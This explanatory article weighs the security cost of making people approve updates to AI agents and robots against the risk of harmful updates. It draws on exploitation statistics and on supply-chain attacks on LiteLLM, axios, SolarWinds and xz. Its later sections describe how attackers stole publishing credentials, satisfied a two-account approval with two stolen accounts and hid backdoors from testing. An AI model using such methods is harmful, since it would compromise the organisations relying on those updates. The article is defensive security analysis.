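# Human approval of software updates to AI systems

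## What an update to an AI system changes and how it reaches the device

An update is any change that a supplier makes to a system already in use, whether to its code, AI model, instructions, tools or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware). Some companies and households put an approval gate in front of updates, so that nothing is installed until an authorised person agrees. Suppose a supplier publishes a security fix, an update that closes a known vulnerability, for the software agent that handles a company's invoices. It is six on a Friday evening, and the only administrator who may approve the fix is away until nine on Monday morning. The company then has an exposure window of 63 hours, during which it runs software with a vulnerability that the supplier has just made public. Attackers sometimes need less time than that to exploit a published flaw. An automatic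 update, which installs without anyone deciding at that moment, would have closed the vulnerability on Friday night. But it would also have changed a program that can move the company's money before anyone there had looked at the change, and updates occasionally cause harm themselves.

The company runs its agent as a program on its own server. The program sends text to a model that a supplier hosts, gets back a decision about what to do next, and acts on it in the company's mail, ordering and payment systems. A company can also have the supplier run the agent program. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, in September 2026 OpenAI released a public beta of its Agents API, in which OpenAI manages the agent software and customers connect their own tools. Under that arrangement, the supplier would presumably install a fix to the agent software on Friday even if the administrator was away.

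1X (2026), an American robotics company, announced in April 2026 that it had begun full-scale production of NEO, a humanoid home robot, with first customer shipments planned for the same year. NEO carries a computer that handles perception, decisions and safety-critical functions. 1X says Redwood, a model that controls the robot's walking and handling of objects, runs entirely on that onboard hardware. Voice control also uses a language model outside the robot, according to OODA Loop's *1X's NEO humanoid gains autonomy with new Redwood AI model*. A robot with an onboard model can therefore also rely on a hosted one, which the supplier can change without sending anything to the robot.

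### The layers and who can change them

An AI system has several layers, and the power to change a layer depends mostly on whose computer it runs on.

| Layer | On the owner's device | In a hosted system |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The device maker; the owner may have a say in the timing | The host |
| Operating system | Its publisher or the device maker; the owner or an administrator may set the timing | The host |
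| Agent software, which passes work between the model and the tools | Its supplier publishes; the owner or an administrator installs it or lets it install itself | The host |
| Third-party packages, code from other developers on which the agent software relies | Their developers publish; the agent's supplier or an administrator picks the version | The host picks the version |
| Connected tools, such as a calendar or a payment system | Whoever runs the tool | Whoever runs the tool |
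| Standing instructions, the text that tells the model how to behave in every task | The supplier for its own text; the owner for anything the owner adds | The host for its own text; the customer for the customer's |
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers | Whoever can replace the file: often the owner of a PC, usually the maker of a robot | The host; the customer picks among the versions on offer |

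The company's agent belongs in both columns because its software is on the company's server and its weights are with the supplier. An approval gate on the server covers updates to the software but not to the weights.

Customers of a hosted model control which weights they use only through the model name they choose. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it gives each new version a new ID. OpenAI's page on *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes "snapshots" that serve the same purpose. Fixing a system to one named version is called version pinning. Customers can also choose a name that the provider points to newer models over time. OpenAI introduced chat-latest in May 2026 and pointed it to a newer model in June, August and October. It advises customers to use other models for production work.

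Even when a user pins a model ID, Anthropic can change the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety, and the sampling logic that picks each piece of text from the model's probabilities. These all sit outside the model's weights, and Anthropic acknowledges that changing them occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The pin also expires, because each ID has its own retirement schedule. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down four transcription models the following February. Their users had six months to move to something else and could choose the date within that period, but they could not decline the change.

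Connected tools can change without any installation. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server gives the agent a list of available tools. The server can change the list during a session and notify the agent's software, which should then fetch the new one. In a forum post on *MCP*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor ignored these notices mid-session and that Anthropic's Claude Code did the same. The company's administrator could therefore approve every version of the agent program and still find that a tool had gained a new function, or that the agent was using an outdated list.

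### From build to restart

To fix a flaw in the robot's wireless software, engineers at the maker correct the code and build an image, the file that holds the new software. They sign it with a private key, or with several keys held by separate parties, as in the vehicle-update standard Uptane. The robot holds the matching public key, which it can use to check that the file comes from the maker and has arrived unaltered. The image is accompanied by a manifest, which Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz define in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things Devices* as a concise, machine-readable document that describes the image and helps to protect it.

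The next step is publication, the first point at which someone outside the engineering team can intervene. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes a design for connected devices in which the people who write the firmware cannot upload it to the server and start an update themselves. They give it to the device operator, who decides whether to deploy it. A hospital with a thousand monitors might be its own operator. The maker of a home robot probably fills both roles, in which case the decision to release is internal and the owner never sees it.

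Once the image is on the server, the robot either finds it by checking at intervals or receives a notice from the server. Before downloading the image, it reads the manifest and checks that the signer is authorized to update the robot. An attacker who controls the network connection can always block the download, so a fix the owner has approved may not reach the robot. The Update Framework, a design for secure update systems, acknowledges this limit and requires only that the system detect when it cannot update.

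The robot then checks the signature, confirms that the image is meant for its own model, and compares the manifest's sequence number with that of the software it already runs. The sequence number matters because the signature on an old update stays valid. In the National Academies workshop proceedings *Software Update as a Mechanism for Resilience and Security* (2017), Kevin Fu, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described how attackers could trick users into installing a genuine, properly signed package that was out of date and full of known holes. Some products also skipped the signature check. Fu's students once took full control of a computer through the updates of McAfee's antivirus software, which did not verify them. Even when every check works, the checks establish only who made the file and that it is the right, current file for the device, not whether the new software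 behaves well.

A person can have a second chance to intervene just before installation. Moran notes that the final decision may sometimes need the user's confirmation for safety reasons. For example, installing an update could be dangerous while a robot is carrying a laundry basket down the stairs. During installation, the device writes the new software to storage, and it must be able to survive a power cut while doing so. On restart, a small program called the bootloader checks the software image again and starts it. If the image is invalid, the bootloader must either start another valid image that it has kept or obtain a fresh copy. Keeping the previous version also allows rollback, a deliberate return to that version after an unsatisfactory update.

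Some updates take effect only when the user restarts the program, which gives the user some control over them. Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on the user's own machine, installs updates in the background and applies them the next time the user starts it, according to Anthropic's setup guide. If an update fixes a flaw but the user leaves a session open for four days, that session keeps running the flawed version until the restart, even though the fix is already installed.

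Organisations do their own work between the supplier's release and the restart. *Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2020), a review of 72 studies, divides this work into five phases. Staff learn of the patch and acquire it, scan their systems to see where it applies and how urgent it is, test it, deploy it, and then watch for interruptions. In the Friday case, the administrator's absence delays the later phases, though colleagues could scan and test over the weekend if only deployment needs her approval. For the hosted model, nearly all the steps take place in the supplier's data centre, so the company cannot hold back a change before it takes effect and can at most test the model's answers afterwards.

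### Four installation settings

Suppliers offer many options for when an update is installed, but most amount to one of four settings. These settings differ in what happens if nobody acts.

With silent installation, updates are installed without the user's approval. This is the default for Claude Code when it is installed with Anthropic's own installer. The user can switch from the "latest" channel to a "stable" one, which Anthropic keeps about a week behind and which omits releases with major faults. Switching delays updates in general but doesn't let the user decide on individual ones.

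Automatic installation with postponement gives people notice of an update and a limited right to delay it. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, has an automatic updater that is off until the user enables it. According to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*, once an update is due, the system waits for current work to finish and then counts down for one minute. If the work has not finished after 15 minutes, the update starts anyway. An administrator may postpone the update once, by an hour.

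With notification only, the system reports that a new version exists but does not install it by itself. OpenClaw's "extended-stable" channel, for example, checks for updates at startup and every 24 hours and shows a hint when one is available.

With manual installation, a person also has to look for updates. An OpenClaw user who turns off update checks gets no notices, so the old version stays until someone looks for a new one. Starting a manual update from OpenClaw's control panel opens a dialogue box that shows the update target, the version numbers when known, and the effect of the restart. The update doesn't begin until the user confirms.

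In the Friday evening example, silent installation closes the security hole within hours, provided the restart happens. Automatic installation with postponement does the same, because the person who could have postponed it is away. Under notification only, a message waits in the administrator's inbox until Monday, and under manual installation the wait has no set limit. Only these last two settings have an approval gate in the strict sense. A right to postpone is weaker, because the update goes ahead unless somebody objects in time.

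Technical guidance and law both address this choice. NIST's *Software Update*, a list of abilities for connected devices from the American standards institute, includes a way to switch updating on or off and to restrict it to authorised people or processes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, goes further and makes automatic installation of security updates the default where applicable, with an easy opt-out, notice to the user and the option to postpone temporarily. This is close to the second setting. Moran argues that small connected devices should update without user involvement, partly because many have no screen on which to ask, while other computers should update in line with their users' preferences and consent. A household robot fits neither category well, because it is a connected appliance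 but also a powerful computer that can ask its owner aloud.

### Security fixes, feature changes and behavioural updates

The European default applies to security updates, so it assumes that they can be distinguished from other updates, which is possible in principle. A security fix closes a known vulnerability and should leave everything else unchanged. A feature change adds, removes or rearranges a function, for example by adding a button to the robot's app or letting the company's agent read a new type of file. A behavioural update alters the model's weights or standing instructions, which changes what the system does without providing a line-by-line account of how its behaviour differs.

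1X's NEO robot received a behavioural update in January 2026. According to the company's *Latest AI Updates*, the 1X World Model, a video model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, became NEO's "cognitive core" and let it attempt tasks it had not seen before. A change like that can affect the response to any request the owner makes. 1X told The Robot Report that NEO would gain abilities with every software update, and early buyers paid $20,000 on that understanding. An owner who refused all behavioural updates for safety reasons would keep the robot as it was on delivery.

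In practice, one package often contains several of these classes, partly for a technical reason. Moran explains that developers of small devices commonly compile all the software into a single image, so a corrected network driver and a new function arrive in one file. Larger computers can receive their applications separately, and a robot with NEO's hardware could in principle receive its model separately from its operating system.

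Each release normally contains the changes made in earlier ones, so users often can't install one change without the others, even where the files could be separated. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists a fix in version 2.1.114, of 18 April 2026, for a crash in the dialogue in which an agent asks for permission to use a tool. The previous day's version had changed how the program starts, so a user with a version older than both who wanted the fix also got that change. A supplier can avoid this by issuing the fix for older versions as well, but then it has to maintain and test several versions side by side.

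A single change can belong to two classes. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI corrected a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, encoded images. This was a bug fix, though not a security fix, and the models kept their names. It also changed how they performed on visual tasks, including operating a computer by looking at the screen, and OpenAI recommended that customers who used images run their evaluations again. A company whose agent read scanned invoices through one of these models would have had a better agent from that day, but would not yet have tested it with the change.

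The administrator who returns on Monday may therefore find one package that contains the fix for the hole, a redesigned menu and new standing instructions for the agent. Unless the supplier has split the package, she can only accept all of it or leave the hole open.

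## How much risk builds up while a security fix waits

The risk of leaving the flaw unpatched until Monday depends on how soon attackers start to use it. The exposure window begins when the supplier publishes the fix and ends when the device runs the corrected version, so it includes the download, any wait for approval and the restart. In the Friday case, the wait for approval takes up nearly all of the 63 hours. Attackers sometimes know of a vulnerability before its supplier does, but during that earlier period the owner has nothing to install. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) separates the two situations by date, classing exploitation as zero-day if attackers used the flaw on or before the day of its disclosure and as n-day if they acted in response to the disclosure. An approval gate lengthens only the period after the fix is published.

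Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. The notice usually names the product and the type of flaw, and anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them. If the new version of the invoice agent checks the length of a file name and the old one doesn't, comparing them reveals the missing check. With open-source software, the changed lines are public. Attackers still have to work out how to reach the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw.

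Older research supports this account. Arora and colleagues (2006), cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that attacks become more frequent for a while after someone discloses a flaw and after the supplier releases a patch. Bilge and Dumitras studied data from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attack volume rose by up to five orders of magnitude, according to the review of their work in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). Installing a patch quickly is therefore worthwhile even when some attackers knew of the flaw before disclosure, because many more will learn of it afterwards.

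### How soon attacks begin

VulnCheck, a security company, lists vulnerabilities that it has evidence attackers have used. It compares the date of the earliest evidence with the date the vulnerability appeared in CVE, the public catalogue that assigns a number to each known vulnerability. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers 495 from the following six months.

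| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36.2%) | 148 (29.9%) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before publication day fell, but approval has little influence on those attacks. For a company that takes days or weeks to approve an update, the figures for the first month matter more. Attackers exploited almost as many flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication in half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that the median time between a CVE's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list also fell, from 120 days to 80. Part of the change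 may have happened because there were more new vulnerabilities to attack.

VulnCheck uses the CVE date as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of a flaw, but the fix can come out before or after that date. The table also includes only exploited flaws, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a newly published flaw is to be exploited.

Other measurements give much shorter times, mostly because of how they average. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean time to exploit of −7 days, meaning that exploitation came an average of seven days before the patch. The estimate is based on investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's security firm. But a few very early attacks can pull a mean far down. For example, one flaw that attackers used 312 days before its patch cancels out 31 flaws that they first used ten days after theirs. Long delays can also pull a mean up. Householder and colleagues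 (also reviewed in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*) found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities. The median time until the code was published was 2 days, but the mean was 91.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reports the steepest fall in time to exploitation. It groups 1,632 exploited flaws from the European Vulnerability Database by year of publication. The mean time to exploitation drops from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. Much of that drop probably comes from the method. Attackers have had eight years to first exploit a flaw from 2018, but the paper dates from July 2026, so a flaw from that year could enter the sample only if they exploited it within months. The paper's projection of a one-hour median by 2030 extends the same kind of trend and has the same weakness.

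Counts of recent, serious flaws avoid some of these problems. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, confirmed that 146 newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 were exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Together with VulnCheck's figures, this suggests that early exploitation has become more common, but that the change is far smaller than the drop from years to days that the cohort averages imply.

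### An agent framework attacked within a day

Langflow is an open-source framework for building AI agents, with more than 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 17 March 2026, a critical vulnerability became public that let attackers run their own code on a Langflow server without a password. The security company Sysdig had set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. According to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), the first attempt on a honeypot came within 20 hours of disclosure, and an attacker first extracted sensitive data just under 25 hours after disclosure.

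If attackers had responded the same way to the invoice agent's fix, the first attempt would have come by two o'clock on Saturday afternoon and the first theft by seven that evening, 38 hours before the administrator returned. Even an approval decision made within one working day would have come too late to prevent the theft.

The comparison has limits. Anyone on the internet could reach the decoys, while a company's agent may sit behind a firewall that blocks outside connections. Attacks on decoys also show that someone was searching for vulnerable servers, but they don't measure what share of real servers attackers broke into. Sysdig counted hours from disclosure, so its figures match an exposure window only for users who could get a fix on the same day.

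### More fixes, released more often

AI has clearly increased the number of flaws that suppliers find. Microsoft publishes most of its security fixes once a month, and from January to June 2026 each release had between 59 and 206, by the BleepingComputer count in ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026). The July release had 622 and the August release 421. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) gives 974 for September, a record 1,413 for October and 1,094 for November, with the November figure taken from Microsoft's release notes. BleepingComputer counted 1,235 for November, but that included 142 flaws in the Edge browser. In November 2025, Microsoft had fixed 63. Microsoft credits advances in AI with helping it find and fix so many, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

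Microsoft ships security fixes in packages, so administrators don't have to approve each one separately. Splashtop counts 174 Office fixes in seven updates and nine Exchange fixes in one. But these packages mix security fixes with other changes. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026), November's main Windows 11 update also repaired a printer fault introduced by the October update and adjusted the clock for Cuba's daylight saving time. It tightened the signature check on PowerShell scripts, small programs that administrators use to automate their work, so some scripts that previously passed may now fail.

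Google has moved Chrome from a new stable version every four weeks to one every two, partly so that security fixes arrive sooner (Kumari, 2026, *Why your devices may get more security updates*). Apple used to put most security fixes into its broader iOS releases, but at the end of June it published iOS 26.5.2, with a long list of security fixes, ahead of the next planned version. According to ITPro's *Apple’s iOS update cycle overhaul*, Apple told Reuters that this was part of a change of strategy, made because AI tools find vulnerabilities at scale. Separate security releases also make approval easier, since users can accept a fix without waiting for or accepting new features.

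When software is released more often, a company with slow approval spends more time on an outdated version. If it takes a week to approve each Chrome version, it is behind a quarter of the time under a four-week release cycle and half the time under a two-week one. Security fixes released between versions add to that time. Chrome's release of 3 November 2026 fixed 213 vulnerabilities, and the following week Google released another that fixed nine, one of which attackers were already using. A company with a one-week approval process would have finished approving the first release just as the second, more urgent one arrived.

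### How long installation takes in practice

Organisations often take weeks to fix even flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of such flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about sixteen times the Friday exposure window. The percentages and the median come from Verizon, and officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cite them in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

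Verizon's figures don't separate automatic from manual installation, so they can't show how much of the 43 days comes from waiting for approval. Organisations also spend time finding the affected systems, testing the patch and arranging restarts. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the large monthly releases add to the strain on security teams, which often have to test updates before deploying them. An organisation that removed the approval step would still have to do much of that work unless it also gave up testing.

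An automatic updater's settings imply an upper limit on how long a fix waits. A device that checks for updates once a day and restarts every night should run the fix within about two days, if the download succeeds. It can take longer in practice, because automatic updating may not cover everything on the device. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November*, the fix for the Outlook flaw that attackers were using in November came through the Office update, not Windows Update. A company that had automated only Windows Update would have left that flaw open. Lee Neely, an instructor at the SANS Institute, told readers to check every device for Apple's November fixes and not to assume that they had gone out automatically.

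### Which fixes are urgent

Most vulnerabilities never appear in any record of attacks. By mid-November 2026, suppliers and researchers had published some 95,000 vulnerabilities (CVEs) that year, and CISA had added 217 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, according to Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs on Security. That is roughly one addition for every 440 new vulnerabilities, or 0.23%. VulnCheck's longer list gives a higher ratio, 1.4% in the first half of the year. Even at that rate, a company that treats every fix as an emergency will spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody is known to have attacked.

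CISA created its catalogue in 2021 and required civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws in it by set dates. In June 2026, it replaced those deadlines with a scheme based on four factors: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the sixteen possible combinations, which this table condenses.

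| The system and the attack | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Automatable only | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Exposed only | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
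| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

CISA examined one agency's vulnerabilities and found that 1% needed a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

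A flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has exploited it, so the first victims get no warning from it. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover the period when attackers are already using a flaw that isn't yet listed. The other three questions partly make up for this, since an unlisted flaw can still get a three-day deadline.

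The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a score every day for every CVE, based on attacks that security firms have observed and on features of the vulnerability itself. The score covers exploitation anywhere, so a score of 5% doesn't mean that a particular company has a 5% chance of being attacked.

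EPSS seems least reliable for the fastest attacks, which matter most to someone deciding whether a fix can wait over a weekend. In *Certifying Ghosts*, 42% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a day had scores below 10%, so a low score on the day of release is a weak reason to delay. Most vulnerabilities score low, so even a good predictor will miss some cases among them, and a company that acts on high scores first may still do better than one that picks at random.

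Severity ratings can also fail to show which flaws attackers are using. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft rated in November, only one, in Outlook, was already under attack, and it was also the only one rated as low as "Moderate". According to Splashtop, this was the third month in a row that the exploited flaw was rated below "Critical". CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to fix the Outlook flaw.

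The low odds for each vulnerability can also mislead, because the administrator approves whole packages, which may contain many fixes. Suppose a package contains 100 fixes, each for a flaw with the 1-in-440 chance of exploitation that the CISA figures imply, and that these chances are independent. The chance that attackers will use at least one of the flaws is about 20%, compared with under 1% for a package with three fixes. So the rarity of exploitation is a better reason to delay a small update to an obscure tool than to delay a monthly operating-system update, even if nobody knows which flaw in the larger package is dangerous.

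### Whether past frequencies still hold

All these frequencies describe attackers who had to choose which flaws to exploit, because writing an exploit took skilled work. Most published flaws were presumably not worth the effort. If AI can read a fix and produce a working exploit with little effort, attackers can try many more of them. Windows Latest (2026) reports that AI can help attackers do this within hours of a flaw becoming public, and that Microsoft now advises organisations to defer updates for less than three days. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive that contains the new deadlines, says only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and its possible exploitation.

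The data up to mid-2026 don't show a surge in attacks. The ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Attackers had used about the same proportion of the vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI tools, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Kutscher also doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

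But danger can grow even as the ratio falls. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) found that by the middle of the year, new CVEs had grown by 49% and known exploited vulnerabilities by 13%. Those figures alone would cut the ratio by about a quarter, much as VulnCheck observed, even though more flaws were under attack. Companies have to worry about the number of flaws under attack, and they are no safer just because researchers have also found thousands that attackers ignore.

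Exploitation data also lag behind the fixes. VulnCheck's count ends in June, just before Microsoft's monthly totals passed 600, and half of the flaws in that count took more than 80 days to show signs of exploitation. The flaws that Microsoft fixed in October may therefore not appear in such statistics until 2027. EPSS has the same lag because it is trained on past attacks. Some early evidence still suggests that few of the flaws are being exploited. By mid-October, CISA had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its catalogue that year, although the company had fixed more than 4,000.

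For now, the old frequencies still seem a fair guide to flaws that are hard to reach or that work only if a person does something, such as open a file, but not to flaws that let anyone on the internet take over a program without a password. CISA's scheme already sets a three-day limit for flaws of this second kind, even before anyone has seen an attack, if attackers can automate the whole process. The Langflow flaw would probably qualify, but the first attacker needed less than one day.

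## When the update itself does the harm

Installing a fix quickly helps only if the new version is better than the old one, and sometimes it is worse. A malicious update contains code that an attacker has inserted. A faulty update contains a mistake by the supplier. An unwanted update works as the supplier intended, but against the interest of the device's user. A safeguard against one of these is often useless against another. For example, a signature check does not detect a supplier's mistake.

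### LiteLLM and axios, March 2026

The company's invoice agent could easily include LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes a program's requests to models from many suppliers. A gateway like this often holds the keys to its owner's accounts with all those suppliers. Developers install LiteLLM some 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. In March 2026, attackers used LiteLLM for a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or updates they trust.

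The attack began with an update that nobody had checked. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning its version, and attackers had compromised Trivy. The scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM because they were stored in the same environment. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give this account in *Security Townhall Updates*. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed the project's normal release process, so its public source code stayed clean.

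Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to other computers, and sent them to the attackers. The code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, so installing the package was enough to trigger it. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a bug in 1.82.8 made the code start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the crashes exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed otherwise. That may go too far, since a security company says its automated scanner took only minutes to catch the axios attack a week later.

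The sources differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figures are probably more reliable. FutureSearch's figures work out to about 1,000 downloads a minute and PyPI's to about 780, so most of the gap between the totals comes from the different durations.

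Download counts overstate the number of victims because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the attack still reached many organisations. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Even after the package is removed, the attackers can use the stolen credentials until the owners replace them.

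Version pinning, which fixes the version of a package to install, protected many users. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no fixed version and fetched the newest one. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and the packages it needs, were unaffected because the image used pinned versions. But some people install LiteLLM without choosing it, because other software depends on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that rely on it directly, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. An administrator could therefore approve an unrelated agent framework and receive the malware with it, without seeing LiteLLM's name.

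If the attackers had uploaded these versions on the Friday evening in the earlier example, PyPI would have quarantined them long before the administrator came back on Monday. Her approval gate would have protected the company, but only because she was away. If she had been at her desk and approved the update within an hour, the gate would not have stopped it.

The axios attack followed on 31 March. Axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to send web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to Koi's *Axios Compromised*. An attacker published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The first belonged to the current series and the second to an older one, so staying on the older series was no protection. Both versions installed a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer.

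The attacker had first tricked the lead maintainer using impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to extracts from his account carried by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. The attacker then got malware onto his computer and stole his npm credentials. According to itmania.ro, the deception began about two weeks before the release, and the malicious versions stayed online for about three hours. Breached Company gives the dangerous period as 00:21 to 03:15 UTC. At its average rate, axios would have been downloaded about 1.7 million times in that period, but an unknown share of those downloads would have been older, safe versions.

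The malicious releases added a new package, plain-crypto-js, which ran a script on installation and then removed its traces. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* warns that anyone who inspects the installed files afterwards will find nothing wrong. More evidence was available before installation. Koi says its scanner flagged both releases within minutes, partly because of the new package. Koi sells security products, so it has an interest in making this claim, but other scanners could also treat an unfamiliar package in a minor release as a clue. SANS reports that organisations were safe if they had pinned axios or blocked automatic installation scripts.

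The way the releases reached npm was another clue. With trusted publishing, a project's automated build system proves its identity to the registry and uploads the release, so no developer needs a long-lived password for it. Datadog Security Labs found that the genuine version 1.14.0 had been published this way, while the attacker published directly from the maintainer's account. A customer who accepted only releases made through trusted publishing would have rejected the malicious version.

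### A signed release and a stolen approval

FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers would have had to break into the project's build process instead of stealing a password. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, but attackers later broke into the build process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October.

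In May, someone at LiteLLM put the master key to an experimental system in a public repository. The team noticed and flagged it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), an attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain a token (a digital pass) belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. From there the attacker obtained the tokens of two more engineers.

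LiteLLM also had its own approval gate. Only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish a release, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains. At the start of that week, the team relaxed this rule so that two engineers could send bug fixes to customers every day. The attacker then started the release from one stolen account and approved it from another. The system required approval from a second account, but this did not guarantee that a second person had looked at the release.

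PyPI offered version 1.107.0 for less than two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in that time. The malware searched for cloud credentials and the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Even customers who checked the signature on the official container image would have accepted it. But the image's build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm".

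### SolarWinds and xz

The attacks on LiteLLM and axios lasted hours, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden can do so for much longer. SolarWinds, an American software company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company's build system and inserted a backdoor, a hidden way in, while the system was compiling Orion. SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate and sent it to customers from March 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December, after the attackers broke into its own network.

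SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an infected version. The attackers went further into only a small share of these customers' networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation and checked for security tools before becoming active. A customer who tested the update for a few days would therefore have seen Orion working normally.

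The attacker behind the xz backdoor was even more patient. xz is a file compression package included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, gradually won the maintainer's trust and was allowed to publish releases. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. The attacker hid part of the malicious code in test files and put the instructions that activated it in the release archive but not in the public source repository.

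Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing a database's performance when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on Openwall's mailing list on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test editions of Linux and editions that take new packages continuously. The stable editions, which usually wait months before adopting a new version, did not yet include it.

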